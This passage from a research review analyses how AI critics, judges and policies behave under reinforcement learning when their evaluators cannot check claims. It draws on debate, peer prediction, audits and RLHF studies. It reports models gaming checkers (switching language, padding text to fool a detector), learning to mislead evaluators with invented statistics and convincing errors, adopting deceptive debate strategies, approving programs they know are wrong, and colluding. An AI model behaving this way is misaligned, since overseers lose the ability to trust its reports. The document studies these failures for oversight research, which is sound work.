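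where T is the number of statements in the answer and F the number that a checking program confirms. B is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ set the weight of each part. Training on this reward raised the share of correct statements by an average of 23.1 percentage points and the number of correct statements by 23%.

The checking program searched the web and did not argue with anyone, so this is not direct evidence about critics. A critic could also complain that an answer is vague, and the policy might then gain less from being vague. But the evaluator would have to decide how much detail the question needed, and it may not be able to check that either.

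The evidence that policies learn to write answers that are hard to criticise is mixed. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the policy trained with a critic still relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, both of which leave fewer steps to dispute. But the policy also developed these habits without a critic, and the critic learned to point out skipped steps, so the habits did not reliably protect the policy from criticism. Elasky and colleagues mention an older finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but that could be because their answers contain fewer flaws.

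Policies defend themselves in replies to the critic, but researchers have not shown that a policy learns to build defences into its first answer because doing so increases its reward. Google DeepMind already instructed the policy to prepare its solution for an opponent's scrutiny, so defensive writing might appear in that work even without the reward.

The idea that conventional answers earn higher rewards is only a conjecture. An objection to a familiar method may sound less believable than the same objection to an unusual one, which would lower q. To test this, researchers would have to compare conventional and unusual answers of equal quality. Conventional answers may not need a higher reward to become dominant, because in the model of Rad and colleagues the most common of several equally rewarded answers displaces the rest. Since conventional answers are common and often right, the findings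 of Egashira and colleagues suggest that accuracy would stop improving rather than collapse. The policy would lose unusual answers that were better than the standard one.

### Approving bad answers and rejecting good ones

The reward gap alone does not support Elasky and colleagues' argument that approving a flawed answer does more harm than rejecting a sound one. The gap shrinks by 0.1 whether evaluators approve another 10% of flawed answers or reject another 10% of sound ones. Rejecting a sound answer also does harm under GRPO, because its reward falls below the average of any group that contains an approved answer, and training then makes the rejected answer less likely.

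A better reason is that the policy can often work around wrongful rejections while still learning the task. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that rejected every correct answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. This checker rewarded only correct answers, whereas the checker that approved any answer containing "python" also rewarded wrong ones.

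The argument is also stronger when sound answers are rare. At a gap of 0.3, the model trained by Rad and colleagues solved 16.0% of problems when the evaluator's only errors were wrongful rejections, and 14.6% when its only errors were wrongful approvals. The researchers link this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but by their own formulas that effect favours the evaluator that makes only wrongful approvals, which produced the lower score.

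The low starting accuracy is a more likely explanation. When 12.8% of programs are right, the harsh evaluator approves fewer than 4%, all of them right. The lenient one approves 74%, and more than four-fifths of those are wrong. J/σ is 1.56 for the harsh evaluator and 0.68 for the lenient one, so the policy learns faster from the harsh one. If 90% of programs were right, J/σ would be 0.68 for the harsh evaluator and 1.76 for the lenient one, and wrongful rejections would slow learning more than wrongful approvals.

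These values of J/σ assume large groups of answers. In a small group, the harsh evaluator may reject every answer. The rewards are then all equal, and the policy learns nothing from that group. Rad and colleagues used groups of eight. If every problem were equally hard, 73% of the harsh evaluator's groups would contain no approved program at the start of training. Allowing for this reduces the harsh evaluator's advantage from 1.56 against 0.68 to about 0.75 against 0.60.

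A critic that objects to nearly every answer can lead the evaluator to reject nearly every answer too. If the evaluator believes 60% of uncheckable objections, it rejects every answer in a group of eight sound ones less than 2% of the time. If it believes 95%, this happens 66% of the time, and at 99% it happens 92% of the time. At these higher rates, sound answers seldom do better than answers with checkable flaws, so the policy learns very little about the flaws that the evaluator can recognise.

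This can also happen in one subject while training goes well in others. Egashira and colleagues note that a policy cannot improve in a subject where the checker rejects every answer. For example, if an evaluator believed every objection to encryption code, the policy would learn nothing about writing it well.

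## Why persuasion is selected instead of accuracy

The critic's reward and the policy's both depend on what the evaluator believes. Four premises lead from there to the conclusion that training selects persuasive claims instead of accurate ones:

1. A claim earns reward when the evaluator believes it.
2. If the evaluator cannot check a claim, belief depends on features of the message, such as its detail, fluency and confidence.
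3. Those features are independent of whether the claim is true.
4. Training strengthens whatever earns reward.

If all four are true, training makes uncheckable claims more convincing and does nothing for their accuracy.

Planted bugs and validators loosen the tie between reward and belief, but only for claims that somebody or something can settle.

Some of the best measurements of what moves belief come from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the opinions of almost 77,000 people in the UK on 707 issues. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies. The most effective strategy, supplying facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.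 Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but there were so few strategies that the true value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. Fact-checkers could check these claims afterwards, whereas the participants met them in conversations averaging nine minutes, so many probably took them on trust. A critic facing similar readers could be more persuasive by adding details, whether or not they were accurate.

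Whether an evaluator believes a claim also depends on the speaker's record and on what the evaluator already thinks. The record makes no difference within training, because the messages competing for reward all come from the same critic. The evaluator's opinions could favour true claims if they are mostly right, but a model can adapt to them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, let four models choose which side of a moral question to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side when the judge was described as disagreeing with them, but rarely argued against their own view when given no description.

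Training can strengthen only behaviour that a model already shows some of the time. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model score at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and send the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points for open models with basic chat training, but by only 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively. The researchers suggest that the companies' models gave more uniform replies, which left less to choose from. Similarly, training won't teach a critic to invent a kind of flaw that it never invents, at least until its behaviour starts to vary.

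### Picking the best of sixteen

A small calculation shows how much depends on the evaluator's ability to check. Suppose a critic writes 16 critiques of an answer and training keeps the one with the highest

score = w × accuracy + persuasiveness.

Accuracy and persuasiveness are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The weight w is how strongly accuracy affects the score through the evaluator's checks, so w is 0 if the evaluator can check nothing.

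The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation between accuracy and the score is w/√(1 + w²), so selection raises accuracy by an average of 1.77 × w/√(1 + w²) standard deviations and persuasiveness by 1.77/√(1 + w²).

| Weight on accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Gain in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| w = 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.76 |
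| w = 0 | 0 | 1.77 |

Choosing from more critiques adds little accuracy when the check is weak. At w = 0.1, choosing from 1,000 critiques instead of 16 raises the gain in accuracy from 0.18 to 0.32, while persuasiveness rises by more than three standard deviations.

The calculation assumes that accuracy and persuasiveness are independent. If their correlation is ρ, selecting only for persuasiveness changes accuracy by 1.77ρ standard deviations. A correlation of 0.3 would raise accuracy by about half a standard deviation, and a correlation of −0.3 would lower it by the same amount. For claims that look the same whether true or false, ρ must be zero, since otherwise the evaluator could use persuasiveness as evidence. Most real claims show at least some sign of whether they are true, so ρ can be positive or negative.

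Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the political conversations and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, possibly because a model that has to produce many factual claims for one side runs out of true ones.

### Whether truth is easier to argue for

The main objection to the argument is that ρ is positive because truth is easier to argue for. There are good reasons to expect this. A critic that finds a real flaw can take its details from the answer, while one that invents a flaw must make up details that fit everything the evaluator can see. An honest critic can also answer further questions without contradicting itself. If an opponent is present, it can point out errors in the invented claim. Carro and colleagues describe the core premise of AI debate as the idea that lying convincingly is harder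 than refuting a lie.

Each of these reasons depends on the evaluator being able to check something. A contradiction or a mismatch with the answer exposes a false claim only if the evaluator can recognise it. The advantage of true claims should therefore shrink as the evaluator can check fewer parts of a claim.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence for the objection. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. Two models that had read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. Model judges were right 76% of the time, up from 48%.

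The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by sampling up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. That model was given neither the story nor the right answer. Selection still made judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the debater with the wrong one. In the calculation above, w was zero and ρ was positive.

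Selecting for persuasiveness helped judges when advisers faced an opponent, but hurt them when a single adviser argued for one answer. The researchers assigned that answer so that it was right half the time, and the more persuasive these advisers became, the less accurate the judges were.

The judges could check quotations from the story but not other facts about it. A tool marked each quotation that matched the text exactly, and Khan and colleagues instructed the judges to trust only those. When the researchers allowed arguments but no quotations, model judges became less accurate both in debates and with a single adviser. Model judges did best when they saw quotations and no arguments. The researchers limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because a debater could otherwise make up a different story in which its answer was right.

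Verified quotations did not protect judges from a persuasive lone adviser, though, because the adviser could mislead with real quotations and leave out the passage that mattered. People who were wrong after hearing a single adviser had usually failed to draw out the key quotations. Single advisers still helped overall, since people were right 78% of the time after hearing one and 60% of the time on their own.

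The debaters often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, which may explain some of the advantage of arguing for the right one in this experiment. The models had been through RLHF, which tends to make them honest. The researchers made concessions less common by adjusting the instructions and choosing more plausible wrong answers, but they say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Training that rewards winning might stop models from conceding.

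Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared selecting debate instructions for persuasion with selecting them for truth. They used questions from the same collection and again kept the story from the judge. They started with 35 short instructions on how to debate, and for 20 generations they discarded the worse half in each category and had a model write variations on the rest. One version of the experiment kept instructions that helped debaters win, while the other kept instructions that helped the judge find the right answer. On new questions, the instructions selected for winning often did as well as or better than those selected for truth.

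Persuasion and accuracy can go together for some time, as one run suggests. In that run, the correlation between an instruction's rating for winning and the judge's accuracy on new questions was 0.89. However, the run used only ten questions and included a group of instructions that the researchers had deliberately kept bad, which would raise the correlation.

Another run, on 100 questions, is more concerning. Instructions to argue rationally led for most of it, but instructions to deceive overtook them in the last two generations. The deceptive group had started from instructions such as "You invent data" and "You lie". Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not optimise for persuasion alone. Since the run stopped soon after deception took the lead, it is weak evidence about whether the judge would have stayed accurate.

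Carro and colleagues had models debate moral questions instead of factual ones. They asked four models for their views on each question several times and kept the 145 questions on which all four answered consistently. The models then debated each other with a weaker model as judge, and won more often when arguing for their own view than against it. If sincerity makes arguments more convincing, it would offer some protection against critics that knowingly invent flaws.

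But these questions had no right answers, so the judge had nothing to check and the researchers could not measure its accuracy. The judge also had its own opinions, choosing the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials even though different models argued each time. Language models with similar training are likely to share many moral views, so a debater that argued for its own view may often have been arguing for the judge's.

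A second test makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers showed another model pairs of single arguments by the same debater, one for the debater's own view and one against it. The model rated the arguments against the debater's view as clearer and more relevant. If sincerity improved the arguments, the model should have rated the arguments for the debater's view higher.

### A lone adviser and a debate about COVID-19

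Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked judges whether factual statements about COVID-19 were true, such as the statement that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The judges answered, discussed the statement with GPT-4o, and answered again. Debates between two copies of the model raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, assigned at random to argue the true or the false side, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

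The models cited sources that the judges could not open, so debate helped people who could check neither facts nor quotations. This is the best evidence here that the true side has an advantage even when judges cannot check the claims. The debaters' sources probably contributed. The researchers gave them both reliable and misleading web pages to cite, and found that reliable pages were plentiful while misleading ones often took a targeted search, so the debater on the true side may have had better sources.

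The comparison with single advisers is less reliable. All 68 judges first worked with a single adviser, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had more practice by then. Their accuracy before each debate was only slightly higher than the whole group's had been, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

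With a single adviser, 75% of the judges who initially disagreed were persuaded when the adviser was right, and 51% were persuaded when it was wrong. Accuracy still fell because more judges had started out right than wrong, so more could be misled than corrected. The difference of 24 percentage points may also overstate how much being right helps an adviser persuade, because judges who started out wrong may have held their opinions less firmly and been easier to convince.

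### Approval that rises without accuracy

In the debates and consultations about COVID-19, nobody had trained the models to persuade. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how such training affects people's judgement. Using rewards that imitated human approval, they trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs. Independent evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

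Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but hardly changed how often the answers were right. It also made wrong answers more convincing. Evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers about the passages before training and 65% afterwards. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The reward therefore caused the effect, rather than training as such.

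These evaluators could check more than the judges in the debates, because they could read the passage and run the programs on their own inputs. But they had only three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, which is several thousand words and more than most people can read in that time. Both models invented evidence for wrong answers before and after training, but the inventions looked more convincing after it. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

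Rewarding programs for passing a partial check moved their errors to places where evaluators did not look. In a pilot study, evaluators had tested each program on two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing.

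One of the rewards for the passage questions was learned from human judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected. Truth had an advantage in their debates, but training with this reward made a model more misleading when it argued alone. This fits their finding that persuasive lone advisers make judges less accurate.

### Errors that fool several judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a larger effect with a model as judge. In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several answers to each of a set of primary-school mathematics problems. It then judged the answers without an answer key, and training made the answers it accepted more likely. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate did not rise faster than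 accuracy.

The errors also fooled judges that had played no part in training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each one accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

Models from three different families thus shared much of the same weakness. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before, no more elaborate, and neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong. Using all three judges' agreement as the training reward did not help either. The policy learned to satisfy all three, and a fourth judge outside the training also accepted more errors.

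Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the policy answer without working through the problem first. This gave training many errors to make convincing. If a share p of answers are wrong, and the judge accepts a share b of those and a share a of the right ones, its pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

pb − (1 − p)(1 − a).

This difference is at most p. When Zhou let the policy reason step by step, about 84% of its answers were right, and the difference was only about 0.09. The problem is therefore worst when a policy is near the limit of its ability, which is also when developers most need help with evaluation.

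The result was not inevitable even there, because training strengthens convincing errors only if the policy happens to produce them. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The judge's pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three runs and did not rise in the other two.

Zhou also selected the best of 16 without any training, as in the calculation above. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then picked one that it judged correct. With one program per problem, the share it judged correct exceeded the share that passed the hidden tests by 0.20. With 16 to choose from, the difference grew to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

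This is a surprisingly small gain, since the paper's figures imply that the judge accepted about 88% of correct programs and only 45% of incorrect ones. The judge may have been better at telling easy problems from hard ones than at telling correct programs from incorrect ones for the same problem. Only the latter ability would help with selection, which compares programs for the same problem, as GRPO does in training. A judge's overall accuracy can therefore overstate its usefulness as a reward.

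In the mathematics experiments, the remedy that worked best was making the judge solve the problem before it used the policy's answer. When the judge was only told to recompute the solution and reject doubtful answers, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. That fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first, with the policy's answer still in view.

A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts cannot exceed the share of those problems it gets wrong itself. That limit was about 0.07 here, but the judge accepted 0.719 of the wrong answers. The answers it was shown had therefore influenced its own solutions, regardless of its instructions.

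Zhou also used a stricter version of this check as the reward, in which the judge solved the problem before seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training, so convincing errors were no longer rewarded, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

The remedy depends on whether the judge can solve the problem. On the programming problems, writing a solution first reduced the gap between pass rate and accuracy from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

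### From answers to flaw claims

These experiments are about answers and opinions, and a flaw claim differs from both. A critic whose objection goes unanswered is most like the lone adviser. If flaw claims were believed as often as the advice about COVID-19, evaluators would believe 75% of genuine ones and 51% of fabricated ones. A penalty c between about 1 and 3 would then make genuine claims worth reporting and fabricated ones not worth inventing. That range is comfortably wide, which is a reason not to assume that every claim the evaluator cannot check is worthless.

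The range of penalties that work might change during training. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge accepted right answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, but only 6 points more often afterwards. If the same happened with flaw claims, a penalty that worked at the start would soon be too high or too low.

A critic can also choose which flaw to allege, including one that no quotation, test or counterexample could disprove. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the debater on the wrong side had less freedom, because it had to defend the answer it was given and argue about a story its opponent had also read. Truth should therefore have less of an advantage in critiques than it had in those debates. This argument is stronger for long programs and research papers than for short answers, which have fewer places where an invented flaw would be hard to check.

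However, many flaw claims are narrower than answers. If critics have to name a specific input and output, the results on misleading answers may be too pessimistic.

Letting the policy reply to objections makes the situation more like a debate, and replies did help in the Google DeepMind experiment where critics learned to bluff. But the policy gets more reward if the evaluator rejects the objection, so it has the same incentive to deny a real flaw as an invented one. The COVID-19 debates helped people who could not check the sources, but a large body of research supported the true side, and no such research exists for a flaw in a newly written program.

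Zhou's remedy is also harder to apply to critics. An evaluator that accepted only the flaws it had already found would reject most invented objections, but it would also reject every real flaw it had missed, and those are the flaws the critic is there to find. In a narrower, more useful version, the evaluator could work out what a program prints for a given input before reading the critic's trace. This would have caught the critic that left out a line and concluded that a correct program printed −1. It does not help with a claim that a new encryption scheme is insecure if the evaluator cannot form its own answer.

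## Ways to get information from claims that cannot be checked

An objection the evaluator cannot check is informative only if the evaluator can observe something that is more likely when the flaw is real. Meta-verification, rebuttals and having a judge first commit to its own answer provide such evidence only where experts or the evaluator can check something. Other proposals also depend on checking something, though not always the claim itself.

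### Counting only objections that come with proof

An evaluator can ignore any objection that comes without something to check, such as a failing input, much as the validator did in the RLAC experiments. This encourages critics to word their claims so that the evaluator can settle them. For example, a critic that suspects an encryption program of reusing a random number would have to produce two messages for which the program uses the same number.

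Flaws that nobody can demonstrate still get through, and the critic may even learn to deny them. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, analyse a scheme that pays a model r for an input that reveals a bug and b for the verdict that a program is correct, which the checker cannot verify. Suppose a critic recognises that a program is wrong and has a chance p of finding an input that proves it. Reporting the bug earns pr on average and approving the program earns b, so honesty earns more only when

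pr > b.

With r = 1 and b = 0.2, a critic that can prove half of the bugs it recognises earns 0.5 on average for reporting one. If it can prove only one in ten bugs of a harder kind, reporting one earns 0.1 on average and approving the program earns 0.2, so training teaches the critic to approve programs it recognises as wrong.

The chance p also changes during training. If practice raises it above b/r before the critic stops reporting bugs, the critic can stay honest. Bottman and Oblomkov found that this could happen in runs that started just below the threshold. It did not happen in runs that received random rewards with the same average, presumably because getting better at finding failing inputs did not increase their rewards.

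Setting b to zero removes the incentive to approve bad programs, but the critic still gains nothing from recognising a flaw it cannot prove.

### A critic for the critic

Evaluators who cannot judge an objection might still be able to judge a reply to it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) reason in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that if checking an answer is easier than producing one, criticising a critique should be easier than writing the critique.

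In Wen and colleagues' experiments, two people answered a multiple-choice exam question and showed their working. Another person read both answers, wrote a critique comparing them, and gave their own answer. At the next level, someone read the two answers and two such critiques, criticised the critiques, and answered again. All 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and they could spend up to 20 minutes per question at each level. Because later levels build on more people's work, Wen and colleagues also took a majority vote among separate answers that required the same total effort, using five answers for each critique of critiques.

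| Exam | One person's answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but each exam had only 64 questions, so the critique of critiques beat the vote by about one question in figure reasoning and six in mathematics. Much of the improvement over one person's answer came from having more people work on the question.

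The gains were less consistent when models wrote the answers and critiques. On mathematics questions too hard for most participants, people working alone were right 43.8% of the time. They reached 68.8% by criticising answers from Qwen2.5-72B, which was right 63.3% of the time, and 70.3% by criticising its critiques. Their accuracy fell to 65.6% one level higher. Accuracy also fell at that level in two of the other three combinations of model and exam.

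Without human help, models mostly repeated what they had read. Qwen2.5-14B's critique reached the right answer 1.1% of the time when both answers it was given were wrong, and 55.5% of the time when only one was right, which is little better than choosing between them at random.

These experiments did not reward anyone for being believed, and participants could check a claim by redoing a step of the exam question. The results are therefore weak evidence about critics that are rewarded for false claims nobody can check. If a second critic replies that an objection is false, that reply is itself a flaw claim, about the critique instead of the answer. If the evaluator cannot check the reply, the second critic gets the same reward for denying a genuine flaw as for denying a fabricated one, and a third critic would have the same incentives.

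The chain can end at a reply that someone can check. In the example of the invented program trace, the critic had left out one line, and anyone could have confirmed this once the policy pointed it out. Such replies break a long claim into steps until one is small enough to check. They cannot settle whether the shop wanted to charge for shipping a 50-euro order, because no step of the argument contains that information.

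### Auditing some claims later

Some claims that an evaluator cannot settle today turn out later to be true or false, perhaps because an attacker breaks an encryption scheme or a specialist finds time to read the code. Suppose this happens to a share a of all claims. The evaluator believes each of the rest with probability q, and the critic earns 1 when that happens. If the critic loses P when an audit exposes a fabricated claim, such a claim earns on average

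(1 − a)q − aP.

Fabrication therefore has a negative expected reward when aP > (1 − a)q. If q is 0.6 and audits settle 10% of claims, P has to exceed 5.4. If they settle 1%, P has to exceed 59.4, and if they settle none, no penalty is large enough.

If audits are accurate, the audit penalty never falls on a genuine claim, whereas a penalty for every rejected claim also punishes a critic when the evaluator disbelieves a genuine one. If a confirmed claim earns 1, a genuine claim in the example with 10% audits earns 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64 on average, however large the penalty P is.

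A penalty just above 5.4 deters only claims that the critic has almost no reason to believe. At P = 6, a claim with probability v of being true earns on average 0.54 + 0.1v − 0.6(1 − v) = 0.7v − 0.06, which is positive whenever v is above about 9%. P must be at least 11.8 to stop the critic from gaining by making claims that are more likely false than true.

The condition must also hold for each kind of claim separately. If auditors settle 10% of claims overall but none about encryption, the critic can invent encryption flaws without risk. Delayed rewards are another problem. If a critic had objected in 1990 to the flawed step in the classification of finite simple groups, without giving a counterexample, its reward might have come 36 years later.

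Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the economics of crime and punishment to both the policy and the critic, which they call the solver and the auditor. In their model, the policy gains Ω from giving a persuasive but wrong answer, and a judge reviews a share p of its answers. The judge condemns a flawed answer with probability κ₁ and a sound one with probability κ₀, and each condemned answer loses D. Leaving out accidental errors by the policy, sound answers pay better when

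p(κ₁ − κ₀)D > Ω.

Suppose the judge reviews 10% of answers. If it condemns 90% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones, D has to be more than 14 times Ω to deter the policy. If those rates are 62% and 58%, D has to be more than 250 times Ω. If the judge condemns both kinds equally often, no combination of reviews and penalties is enough.

Successful deterrence can also weaken the critic's incentive to look for flaws. In a simple version of the model, the critic chooses how often to audit without knowing which answers are wrong. Suppose it gains 1 for each flawed answer it catches, loses 0.5 for each false alarm, and loses 0.1 for each audit. Auditing then lowers its expected reward once more than 60% of answers are sound. Something similar happened when Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy and a critic with one of their fixed sets of rewards. As the policy improved, the critic almost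 stopped objecting, declining to object 99.7% of the time midway through training.

One of their proposals is to send the judge every answer that the critic flags and a random sample of the others. Neither model is told in advance which answers are in the sample, and the critic can lose reward for a flaw it missed. A critic that flags nothing therefore cannot keep every error from the judge, but a bad critic can still reverse the policy's incentives. Suppose the judge rejects 70% of the flawed answers it sees and 40% of the sound ones, but sees 40% of all flawed answers and 90% of all sound ones. Flawed answers then lose reward 28% of the time, and sound ones 36%.

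In the main experiment, a small coding model served as both policy and critic. The policy could write a program or decline the task. The critic could either object, by writing a one-line test that the program should fail, or decline to. A controller switched among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had produced good outcomes. The share of tasks on which the policy submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29% with the controller but stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards.

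The policy achieved much of this by declining tasks. When the researchers forced it to attempt those tasks, 86% of its programs were wrong. On a separate benchmark, it also submitted fewer wrong programs than a model trained with a simple fixed reward, but it solved fewer tasks. Each method had only one training run. The experiment shows the value of adjusting incentives when tests can check every answer, as they did here, but it doesn't show whether this works without such checks.

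### Scoring critics against one another

Agreement between critics can be evidence even if nobody checks their claims. In the earlier example, an objection from the cautious critic has a likelihood ratio of 16. Objections from two such critics have a ratio of 16 × 16 = 256 if their errors are independent, and 16 if they always make the same mistakes. For two indiscriminate critics, the ratio is still 1.

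Peer prediction turns this kind of agreement into a reward. Researchers developed it to encourage honest answers in settings such as crowdsourcing, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. It works as follows:

1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question.
2. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability that one participant gives a particular answer, called the target.
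3. The expert reads a different participant's answer, the source, and estimates the probability of the target again.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.
5. The method repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and averages the scores.

Suppose two cautious critics, A and B, each either object to an answer or stay silent. As before, 30% of answers are flawed, and the critics err independently. An expert that knows these figures predicts a 27.5% chance that B will object. The prediction rises to 70% if A objects and falls to 11% if A stays silent. When both critics object, A scores ln(0.705/0.275) = 0.94. The table shows A's average score.

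| What A does | Flawed answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.57 | −0.81 |
| Stays silent | −0.68 | 0.15 |

A does best by objecting to flawed answers and passing sound ones, even though nobody checks the objections. But this works only because B is informative. If B objected to everything, A's choices would not change the expert's prediction, and A would always earn 0.

An established theorem, which Qiu and colleagues adapt, assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. They also prove a new theorem for participants and experts whose starting beliefs differ. Honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

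(16K/ε) ln(K/ε + N/δ).

K measures how much one answer can change a belief and how much starting beliefs vary, and N is the number of possible answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, no participant can gain more than ε by being dishonest. For K = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 4, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and the same number of experts. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the method may work with far fewer people, but evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

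Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. A 135-million-parameter expert model scored the answers, and training on the resulting comparisons restored most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

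In another test, models answered questions alongside copies of themselves instructed to deceive. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. Weak experts often did better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that cannot solve a problem relies more on the source, so a misleading source harms its prediction more and scores lower. The same trend appeared with a model from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which had learned to deceive through training instead of instructions.

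The scores were worse at identifying correct answers. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with one small expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, compared with 0.24 when a model of that size graded the answers directly. Qiu and colleagues say that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are low even for a perfect score. This only partly explains the low correlations, because if half the answers were correct, a normally distributed score that ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one would have a correlation of 0.80. When the researchers averaged results by subject, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

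The theorems cover one participant who deviates while the others stay honest, so they give no guarantee against collusion. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when half the participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were.

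Critics that start from the same model and train on the same reward could collude without planning to. Suppose they all learn to allege a memory leak in programs longer than 200 lines. If the expert overlooks the length, each critic's allegation helps the expert predict the others' allegations, so they all earn reward. The theorems do not rule this out, because they assume that each report depends only on the participant's belief about the answer.

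Honest critics can also make the same mistake. If they all misread a software manual in the same way, their false claims predict one another as well as true ones would. Peer prediction can therefore work without checking individual claims, but only if critics agree mainly because they have noticed the same facts. To test this, developers need answers with known flaws. Qiu and colleagues likewise recommend choosing experts by testing them on a small set of tasks with known answers.

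### Training critics where the outcome is known

Developers can also train a critic on claims that they can check and then rely on its judgments about the rest. Bai, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Verify Less, Evolve More* (October 2026) with claims that take a lot of resources to check. Their critics read a description of a machine-learning program and a proposed change, and predict whether the change will improve the results, worsen them or make no difference. Another model first removes any persuasive language from the descriptions.

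The researchers collected about 28,000 examples in which they had run both versions of the program. They trained the critics first on critiques written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. On 1,500 held-out examples, the two critics were right 60.7% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some of this improvement carried over to 20 tasks that the critics had not trained on. Using the trained critics to choose which ideas to test gave average scores of about 34.2, compared with about 32.6 for untrained versions of the same two models and 30.4 without a critic. The training therefore added only about 1.6 points.

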